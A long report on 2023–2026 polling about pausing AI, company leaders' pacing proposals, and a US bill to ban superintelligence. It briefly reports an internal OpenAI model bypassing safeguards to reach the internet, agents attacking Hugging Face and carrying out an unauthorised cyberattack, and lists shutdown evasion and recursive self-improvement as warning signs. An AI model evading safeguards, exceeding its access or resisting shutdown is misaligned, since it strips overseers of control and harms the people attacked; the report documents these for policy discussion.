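Support for a strict measure can survive opposing arguments. The University of Maryland presented Americans with arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that the United States would restrain itself while its enemies did not, but 74% still favoured the treaty. Support for an AI pause might fall more in the face of opposing arguments, because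 weapons are a narrower and more familiar subject than frontier AI.

### Opinions formed on the spot

Some respondents have no opinion on a subject until a pollster asks for one, and then form one based on how the question is worded. Rethink Priorities called these "pseudo-opinions" and wanted further research to distinguish them from real attitudes. In its poll, 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, although 51% supported a pause.

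People may also have the wrong systems in mind. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked what type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and 6% named generative AI or large language models. Someone who pictures a customer-service chatbot may support "pausing AI" for reasons unrelated to frontier training runs. How a question describes AI could also change what people picture. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm, compared with 48% in a Rethink Priorities survey. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's phrase might have made people think of frightening machines, but its own survey also offered a finer scale of answers, which could explain some of the difference.

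Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey in which 59% of respondents said they understood the basics of how AI works. Their judgments of 12 statements about AI showed a gap between what they knew and what they thought they knew. Since late 2024, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest had fallen from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans had risen from 45% to 56%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period, so some people may base their view of AI on their view of the government. But 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

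### How firm the support is

One reading of these results is that support for a halt is shallow and that pollsters create much of it. Support for AIPI's ban was two-thirds lower when guardrails were an option than when the only alternative was no regulation. It fell from 73% to 26% among Democrats and from 56% to 18% among Republicans. The question did not mention any consequences of making more powerful AI illegal, so few respondents can have weighed them.

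People whose answers change with the alternatives may still have a consistent opinion. Someone who prefers guardrails to a halt, and a halt to no rules, will choose the halt in one of AIPI's questions and reject it in the other. AIPI similarly interprets the support for its ban as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". For most of those voters, a halt was a second choice.

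AIPI also asked about a halt that people may understand better, a ban on new data centres in their community. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails, 38% did. Support for the local ban thus fell by a third, while support for the ban on more powerful AI fell by two-thirds. Rules about AI seem less able to reduce opposition to a nearby building, perhaps because they don't address its water and power use.

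Support for oversight depends less on the alternatives a question offers. AIPI reports between 59% and 78% support across eight questions. These questions covered different measures as well as different wordings, so the range does not show the effect of wording alone. AIPI also mentions split-sample experiments, which give different versions of a question to random groups, but does not say which questions they tested. Its two questions about a ban appear to be the closest thing from 2025 or 2026 to an experiment on how wording affects support for a pause.

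The other reading is that people prefer slower development however the question is worded. The evidence for this is good when a question asks people to choose between caution and speed. At most 8% said AI was moving too slowly in any 2026 poll on pace that reports this answer, and at most 31% chose to continue when the alternative was a pause. It is less certain that a majority favors caution. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast, and Politico's poll found 48% support for a pause. The 66% who preferred guardrails to a ban did not necessarily want AI to slow down either, since AIPI's description of guardrails did not mention pace.

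The better guide for a legislator depends on what else is up for a vote. The Data for Progress question would be close to the real choice if Congress had to choose between the Sanders–Casar bill and no new law. But AIPI's results suggest that most voters would prefer a bill on mandatory safety testing if one were also available.

### What a question on a compute cap would have to state

A compute cap is harder to ask about than a pause because few respondents know what a FLOP is, and a high cap has very different effects from a low one. A good question would have to state:

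- which models the cap would stop, with a familiar model for comparison in place of a number of FLOP;
- whether people could keep using existing models;
- how long the cap would last and who could lift it;
- which countries it would bind, and how inspectors would check;
- what penalty a company would face for exceeding it;
- the main expected benefits and costs, at similar length and without the names of endorsers.

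The answers should include milder and stricter measures as well as "not sure", in an order that varies between respondents. For a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, such a question might read:

> A proposed law would ban companies from training any new AI model with more than about half the total computing that OpenAI used for its 2023 model, GPT-4. Existing models would stay in use. The limit would apply in all countries that signed a treaty, with inspections and heavy fines, until an international agency found that larger models were safe. Supporters say this would give scientists time to learn how to control more powerful AI. Opponents say it would delay medical and economic benefits, and that countries outside the treaty could pull ahead. Which would you prefer: no new rules, required safety tests with no limit on computing, this limit, a complete halt to building more powerful AI, or are you not sure?

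A survey could ask a random half of its sample the same question with a cap far above the compute used to train any model so far. If both caps got the same support, respondents were probably reacting to the idea of a limit rather than its level.

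## Public opinion in other countries

The best comparison between countries comes from Politico's September 2026 poll, in which 48% of Americans supported a pause. Public First, a British polling firm, asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain on the same three days, 13–15 September. It surveyed more than 2,000 people in each country, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to a Ukrainian report on the poll, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

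Respondents chose between two positions: that AI is already advanced enough and further development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because it would bring significant benefits. Support for the pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026). Between 31% and 40% in each country preferred to continue. The pause was more popular in all six countries but had no clear majority in any, since Britain's 51% is within the margin of error of half. Some news reports, such as Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, still reported that a majority wanted a pause.

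The poll offers little evidence that people in a leading AI state are more eager to continue AI development. American support for a pause was in the middle of the range, and the share of Americans who preferred to continue, 31%, was at the low end. Americans were also more alarmed than most. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of them thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries. Political differences were wider in the United States than in Europe or Canada, but even among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, more wanted a pause (44%) than wanted to continue (40%).

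In several of the six countries Public First surveyed, the most common view was that falling behind other countries would be acceptable if it meant developing AI more responsibly and safely. Nearly half of Trump's voters said that the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Spaniards who accept falling behind give up less than Americans who do, because the European Union has almost no developers of frontier models apart from France's Mistral.

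### Britain and Canada

The polling firm Opinium surveyed British adults for the radio station LBC in late September 2026. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that 37% wanted to pause the most powerful AI systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and 18% wanted to stop developing them altogether. If these were two answers to one question, as the report suggests, 55% wanted at least a pause, which is close to Politico's figure. Almost one in four also said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity.

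British polls on a superintelligence ban come from ControlAI, a group that wants a ban and commissioned YouGov to ask about one in 2023 and 2025. In *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), 60% believed that public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging. Fifteen months later, in *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, and 63% supported prohibiting AI that could improve itself recursively. The matching 60% figures are weak evidence that opinion was stable, because the questions seem to have differed.

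The 2025 summary also reports 73% support for halting the "quick development" of superintelligence. That figure may include people who objected only to the speed and wanted a slowdown rather than a halt. ControlAI's summary paraphrases its questions, so it is hard to judge how much the wording raised support. The little independent evidence on a ban also suggests public support. In a 2024 survey by Public First, only 21% of British adults thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 40% had not known that leading AI companies were trying to create one.

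Research Co. asked Canadians the same question about slowing AI development in 2023 and in the summer of 2025, a comparison that the American record lacks. *Half of Canadians Perceive Artificial Intelligence as a Threat* (2025) found that support for slowing development had fallen from 55% to 49%, while support for developing AI as quickly as possible had risen from 20% to 24%. The share who would abandon AI altogether stayed at 13%. The six-point fall in support for slowing AI is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. It occurred even though the share of Canadians who called AI a threat to humanity rose from 46% to 50% over the same period.

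| Country | Poll | Sample | Limit on offer | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | YouGov for ControlAI, 18–19 October 2023 | Voters | Policy to prevent superintelligent AI | 60% |
| Britain | YouGov for ControlAI, 16–17 January 2025 | 2,344 adults | Prohibition of AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% |
| Canada | Research Co., 30 June–2 July 2025 | 1,001 adults | Slow down AI development | 49% |
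| Canada | Research Co., 30 June–2 July 2025 | 1,001 adults | Abandon AI development | 13% |
| Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain | Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | Over 2,000 in each | Pause further development | 45–51% |
| Britain | Opinium for LBC, September 2026 | Adults | Pause the most powerful systems until safeguards are stronger | 37% |
| Britain | Opinium for LBC, September 2026 | Adults | Stop developing them altogether | 18% |

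None of these polls asked about a compute cap. The closest was a 2025 YouGov poll in which 76% of British adults supported monitoring large compute clusters.

### Regulation, trust and worry

Most surveys outside the United States cover regulation or general attitudes to AI. Their results are often more lopsided than those of surveys about a pause, and campaigners can easily present them as support for a pause.

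In autumn 2025, YouGov asked people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain whether it was more important for governments to regulate AI effectively, "even if this slows down the development of AI", or to let it develop freely with less regulation. YouGov's *European Political Monthly* reports that, depending on the country, 55% to 73% chose effective regulation and 11% to 20% chose free development. The German part of the survey covered 1,001 adults between 23 September and 1 October (YouGov, *European Political Monthly Survey Results*, 2025).

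People who choose regulation "even if" it slows AI accept a slowdown as a side effect but may not want one for its own sake, and the question did not mention a halt. A June 2026 poll in Canada used the same phrase, and 68% said that governments must heavily regulate AI and technology companies even if it slows development (Angus Reid Institute, 2026). In the same poll, 74% said that no government is truly equipped to regulate AI quickly enough to keep pace with it. At least 42% of the sample must therefore have wanted heavy regulation while doubting that any government could keep up. Mild regulation has even more support. In August 2025, a Leger poll found that 85% of Canadians wanted governments to regulate AI tools for ethical and safe use (North Shore News, *Poll suggests 85% of Canadians want governments to regulate AI*).

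Many Europeans have no settled view of AI. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* reports that between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, Poland, France, Italy and Hungary were neutral or undecided about its merits. Their answers about a pause could change a lot once the issue becomes partisan.

The international surveys that cover Australia, Japan and India measure general attitudes to AI, not support for limits. In August 2025 Australians, like Britons, Canadians and Americans, were more negative about AI than people in five western European countries (YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*). Pew Research Center's survey of 25 countries, including Japan and India, measured concern, excitement and trust in regulators. Futurism reports that no more than 30% of adults in any of those countries were more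 excited than concerned, and that Australians were among the most concerned. In June 2026 Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan and India. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*.

People's worry about AI is a poor guide to whether they support limits on it. Canada's figures already suggest this, and a nine-country survey of attitudes to military AI gives a stronger example. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) expected people who saw greater risks in AI to be less willing to let armed forces use it, but found that they were more willing. The researchers suggest that some respondents may regard dangerous technology as something their own side needs.

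### China

Two surveys in China have asked about a pause, and neither sampled the general public. For the earlier one, two Chinese research centres, CLAI (long-term AI) and CAIEG (AI ethics and governance), put a questionnaire online within days of the March 2023 open letter, and 566 people had answered by 4 April. In their report, *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), 27% supported a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% wanted a six-month pause on all research into large models. Thirty-one percent were opposed, and 30% did not believe a pause would be effective. Some of that last group might have supported a pause they expected to work.

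The respondents were unusually well informed, since 92% had already heard of giant AI models and many worked in the field. Overall, 91% supported a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services, including 83% of those who opposed the pause.

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China, about "pausing the development of large-scale AI systems for at least six months worldwide". Thirty-five percent were in favour, 43% were against and 21% were neutral or uncertain. More students opposed the pause than supported it even though the word "worldwide" should have removed the worry that China would stop alone.

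Corvino and Li modelled their survey on the one by Rethink Priorities, which found that 51% of American adults supported a pause and 25% opposed it. The seemingly large gap between the two countries is between students at elite universities, some of whom may hope to work in AI, and American adults in general. Asking students at leading American universities the same question would give a better comparison.

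The students may also not have answered candidly. Corvino and Li recruited them through online forums open only to members of each university, and collected their WeChat IDs to pay them. A WeChat ID can identify a person, even if the published answers are anonymous. Corvino and Li considered most of their questions apolitical, except those on government regulation and on cooperation with the United States, where the answers matched the government's preferences. One of them later wrote, in an online discussion of *Survey*, that none of the students they dealt with had seemed worried about taking part.

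Supporting slower AI development does not appear to be forbidden in China. In February 2026 the state newspaper China Daily published an interview with Zeng Yi, one of the researchers behind the 2023 survey, under a headline that ended "Better slow than sorry" (China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026)). A respondent who supports a pause on safety grounds therefore probably takes less risk than one who criticises the government's own use of AI. But people can feel pressure to conform even when they are not afraid, and those who constantly hear that AI is a national priority may say that they like it.

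### Whether optimism reduces support for limits

In surveys about trust in AI and its benefits, the wider Chinese public is far more enthusiastic than people in the West. In an Edelman poll from November 2025, 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States (*Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025)). Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites similar figures from Stanford's AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents and less than 45% of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful.

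The article warns against taking such answers at face value. It describes a "last bus" mentality, the anthropologist Xiang Biao's term for the fear that anyone who misses an opportunity will be left behind for good. The article traces this fear to the 1990s, when more than 24 million Chinese workers lost state-sector jobs. People who think AI is unavoidable may call it beneficial because they fear being left behind if they ignore it. They may also see little point in a pause, which would fit the 30% in the 2023 survey who thought a pause would not be effective. Other evidence suggests that the optimism is real. According to the South China Morning Post (2026), a University College London survey found that fewer than 10% of respondents in China worried that AI would make it harder to find a job.

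Optimism about AI in China does not seem to reduce support for oversight. Among the students, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 85% agreed that the government should regulate it. At least 15% of the sample must have both expected AI to do more good than harm and supported a six-month pause.

In Western countries, optimism about AI does not appear to strongly reduce support for a pause. In August 2025, 49% of Spaniards thought that the benefits of AI would outweigh the drawbacks, compared with 25% to 28% of people in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States. Yet at least 45% of Spaniards supported the pause in Politico's poll, no more than six points below the British figure. The two polls were 13 months apart, and the pattern might not extend to a country as enthusiastic about AI as China.

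Of the surveys covering both China and the United States, the one by Jungherr and colleagues comes closest to measuring support for restraint on AI. The pollster Ipsos interviewed 9,000 people in January 2026 in those two countries, Taiwan and six European countries. They rated six military uses of AI, from decision support to weapons that kill without human control. Differences between countries were moderate, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support everywhere. Chinese opinion on this subject seems less unusual than the figures on trust suggest. But people who reject one use of AI may not want to halt its development.

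### Whether there is a global majority

Politico's poll found that in mid-September 2026, more people in six rich Western democracies wanted to pause AI development than wanted to continue it. Warnings from Anthropic's current and former employees were in the headlines that week, which may have affected the answers. The poll does not show that most of humanity wants a pause. None of the six countries had a clear majority for one, and together they have less than a tenth of the world's population, while China and India have more than a third.

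A global majority for some kind of regulation is more plausible than one for a pause. Large majorities favour regulation in every European country that YouGov surveyed, in Canada and Britain, and in both of the Chinese samples. To show that a global majority supports a pause, pollsters would have to ask the same question in many more countries. Public First and Pew already survey people in Japan and India, and could add a question about a pause. Polling in China would be harder, because Public First's 15-country survey did not include it, and respondents there would need good reason to believe that nobody could trace their answers.

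## Scientists, employees and company leaders who have asked for limits

The open letter of March 2023 proposed the six-month pause that pollsters asked Americans and Chinese students about. Its signers, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable. If the AI laboratories did not agree to one quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. None of the leading laboratories paused.

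Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk without asking for any measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, though none of them had signed the letter. Their signatures are evidence that they took the risk seriously, but not that they wanted to slow down.

In a post that same month, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult, because the benefits were so large and the cost of building it fell every year. They thought it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. But they favoured international inspections, and raised the possibility of an agreed limit on how much frontier capabilities could grow each year, an early form of what the companies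 now call pacing.

AI researchers surveyed in late 2023 were divided over how fast AI should progress. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked people who had published at leading AI venues what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Only about 15% of those contacted responded (2,778 people), and they may have differed from those who did not. The survey was also conducted before AI agents could do much on their own, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

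### From a pause to pacing, June to September 2026

Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in early June 2026, in a statement about AI systems that help build their successors. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to a summary by Fudan University. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's conditions for a pause would require several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

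The headline overstated the request. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic described what a pause would need and promised to discuss it with policymakers, researchers and other companies. Staff at ControlAI, the British group that wants to ban superintelligence, replied with a post called "Anthropic did not call for a pause".

On 10 June Amodei asked more specifically for mandatory testing and a legal power for the government to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Earlier in the year he had favoured transparency laws first and binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* had called that order a gamble, because California passed its transparency law almost three years after ChatGPT appeared and Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years. Amadori, of ControlAI, objected to the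 June plan, saying that restricting deployment is not enough and that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI globally.

In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". "Pacing the Frontier" raised the possibility of slowing AI progress so that alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, could catch up. Most signers of the 2023 letter did not work for AI companies.

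OpenAI moved in the same direction in early September. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements and for international methods of deciding when development "should slow or stop" (ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026)). Days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, borrowed the employees' phrase and set out a plan in three steps:

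1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build the next ones, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He still thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He compared this to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. That is a fair point about alignment research, but he also wrote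 that slowing down would give society time to deliberate, and legislators could have used that time in 2023 regardless of what the models could do.

By that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). Their agreement was limited. Altman endorsed pacing and matched the commitment on evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Neither reply endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

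### The essays of 30 November 2026

Amodei's next essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He nonetheless asked Congress for a law that could stop individual models. It would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would also:

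- make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones;
- let the government block the training or deployment of a model that passed set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes the second power as a temporary halt. Unlike a pause, it would apply to one model at a time, so a developer with better safeguards could carry on. But if no company's safeguards were good enough at some threshold, the effect at the frontier would be the same as a pause. Much would depend on where regulators set the thresholds, and Amodei's proposal is still an outline.

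A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman asked for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before their systems crossed each of a series of thresholds. Unlike in 2023, Altman and Brockman now accept a ceiling, but they would still allow superintelligence, which signers of the October 2025 statement wanted to prohibit until scientists agreed that it was safe. Business Standard notes that there is no agreed measure of how far an AI system exceeds people, so nobody could yet enforce such a ceiling.

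The table compares these requests with the two texts from 2023 and with a draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in October.

| Text | Measure | Who would enforce it | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Pause on training above GPT-4 | Laboratories, or governments if they refused | At least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | – | – |
| Anthropic, early June 2026 | None yet; a pause under discussion | International verification | American and Chinese companies stop together |
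| Amodei, 10 June 2026 | Oversight, with a power to block deployment | United States government | The model is dangerous |
| Amodei, 12 September 2026 | Slowdown | Companies first, then governments | Safety work has time to keep up |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Oversight, with a power to stop release or use | A federal judge | Imminent risk of a catastrophe |
| Amodei, 30 November 2026 | Slowdown, with a power to block training | United States government | Capabilities outrun safeguards |
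| Altman and Brockman, 30 November 2026 | Ceiling on superintelligence | Not settled | Safeguards before each threshold |

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed inspections, testing and possible restrictions on deployment, according to Business Standard. By November 2026, Amodei was asking for a law that could also block a model from being trained. None of the 2026 texts in the table calls for an immediate general pause or a compute cap.

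Some researchers and technologists still want a pause. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, called in November for companies to stop training frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates with China. He was responding to Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had warned that people might lose control of superintelligence. Fithian pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to (Common Dreams). In the same debate, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and said the risk lay in the people who control the technology.

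### Slowing down while holding China back

Amodei's plans depend on restrictions on China, which neither of the 2023 texts asked for. In November he asked the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and act against distillation (InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026)). He also backed three bills that would track exported Nvidia chips more closely, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. OpenAI supports the same bills.

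He reasons that a lead over China gives American companies room to be careful. By his estimate they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. In a separate paper, Anthropic argued that closing gaps in export controls could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that such a lead would also help efforts to talk to Chinese experts about safety.

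A lead might instead make an agreement harder to reach. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model of a two-country race in which the trailing country keeps racing while the leader pauses. In that model, greater fear of a catastrophe makes the trailing country stop, but having fewer chips does not. Amodei's September essay lists four possible agreements with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, for which he cites the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles as a precedent. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

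### The case against a slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown in September. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had objected two days before Amodei's essay appeared. Commentators on the left and right also oppose the plan, though not all for the same reason.

Some think company leaders overstate the risk. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains how he arrived at this. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the attack is weak evidence about products with safeguards. It is better evidence about the risk inside laboratories, where developers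 test models without safeguards, and much of Amodei's plan concerns what happens there.

Others stress lost benefits, such as cures for diseases that more capable AI might find sooner. Amodei agrees that these benefits are large and counts them among his reasons against a pause. The losses from a slowdown depend on its length, and he has suggested that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

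The most common accusation is that the rules would favour the companies asking for them. The prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of stoking fear to obtain regulation that would mainly hurt open models, which anyone can download and modify (The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only established companies could afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence, noting that METR's funders include Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

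Amodei also wants an antitrust waiver. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break competition law, because customers may end up paying more for less. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

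### Whether the companies acted against their own interests

If the companies are asking for limits out of self-interest, they should back rules that burden their rivals more than themselves and avoid burdensome steps of their own. Their conduct only partly fits this pattern.

In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company says the pause hurt its competitive position. The pause gave rivals time to catch up, but it does not prove altruism, because another breach could have done OpenAI more harm.

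Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Dozens of engineers have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

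A six-week delay is long when American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, but it barely changes how much faster Anthropic is moving than in 2025. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Losing six full weeks of work every year would reduce that to about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, though they had fallen the week before and the company had other news that day.

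Anthropic's voluntary measures are also milder than the law it wants. It is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, while Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A company that fears losing ground to its rivals has good reason to do less alone than it would accept as a rule for everyone, so the gap is no sign of bad faith. The proposed wait would also do most to slow whichever company had the best model to use in its research, so it does not look designed to protect the leader.

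The October draft bill gives the critics more support. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could stop a model's release or use only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order, and no other part of the government could suspend a model. In June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and the draft might have protected the company from another suspension. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had done, but weaker than a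 rival bill in the House.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but in the November essay Amodei wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. Midterm elections held between the two made safety legislation more likely to pass. Anthropic may have become more worried in those six weeks, or it may have decided that a strict law was coming anyway and it would rather help write it.

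David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) replied that the concern of Anthropic's leaders was real. He also quoted Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, who agreed but thought the concern made the company hypocritical, because by building AI Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for everyone else to do so. Opponents of limits also have commercial interests. Nvidia, for example, sells chips that customers would need less urgently during a slowdown, and the export bills would close part of its market.

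Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic weakened an earlier pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous, and attributed the change to a political climate that had come to favour national competitiveness over precaution. Amodei now writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed anyone could build AI safely, a judgment the company alone would make.

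## Bills in the United States Congress to pause or ban advanced AI

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 would let the federal government, rather than AI companies, decide whether to halt AI development, and would make it a crime to ignore that decision. Its sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. In a letter that his office published, Sanders told AI companies that their continued race was "a betrayal of your own stated commitments" to pause.

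### From announcement to introduction

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026, before they had released its text. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, calls the bill "forthcoming legislation", but MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* wrongly gives 3 September as the date of introduction.

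The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. The summary that Sanders and Casar released at the announcement defined it to include systems that matched human performance or could easily be modified to match it. By 23 September, the sponsors were describing it as AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, according to their press release (reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). The change removed human-level AI from this part of the definition. Critics who say that the bill bans human-level AI may be thinking of the earlier summary.

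Both versions of the definition also count a system as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government. The later version adds the destruction of humanity. An AI that was extremely good at hacking or designing viruses could meet this test even if it was worse than people at most other things.

### What the bill would forbid

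The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. It would apply to anyone who develops, deploys, owns or funds such a system, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a report from Hong Kong. It would also cover systems that show what the bill treats as early signs of superintelligence:

- evading commands to shut down;
- carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks;
- improving the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
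- recursive self-improvement.

This list could matter sooner than the ban on superintelligence. Nobody has shown that a system exceeds people in most domains, but OpenAI's agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack in July 2026, and Anthropic's models already write most of the code that the company merges. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar called the provision on recursive self-improvement critical and described its target as AI that develops new AI "instead of humans". One of the first disputes for regulators and courts would be whether that includes a model that writes code under an engineer's supervision, and a broad reading would cover how every leading laboratory now works.

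A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce all this with help from a board of scientific advisers. It would monitor frontier systems from training onwards, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

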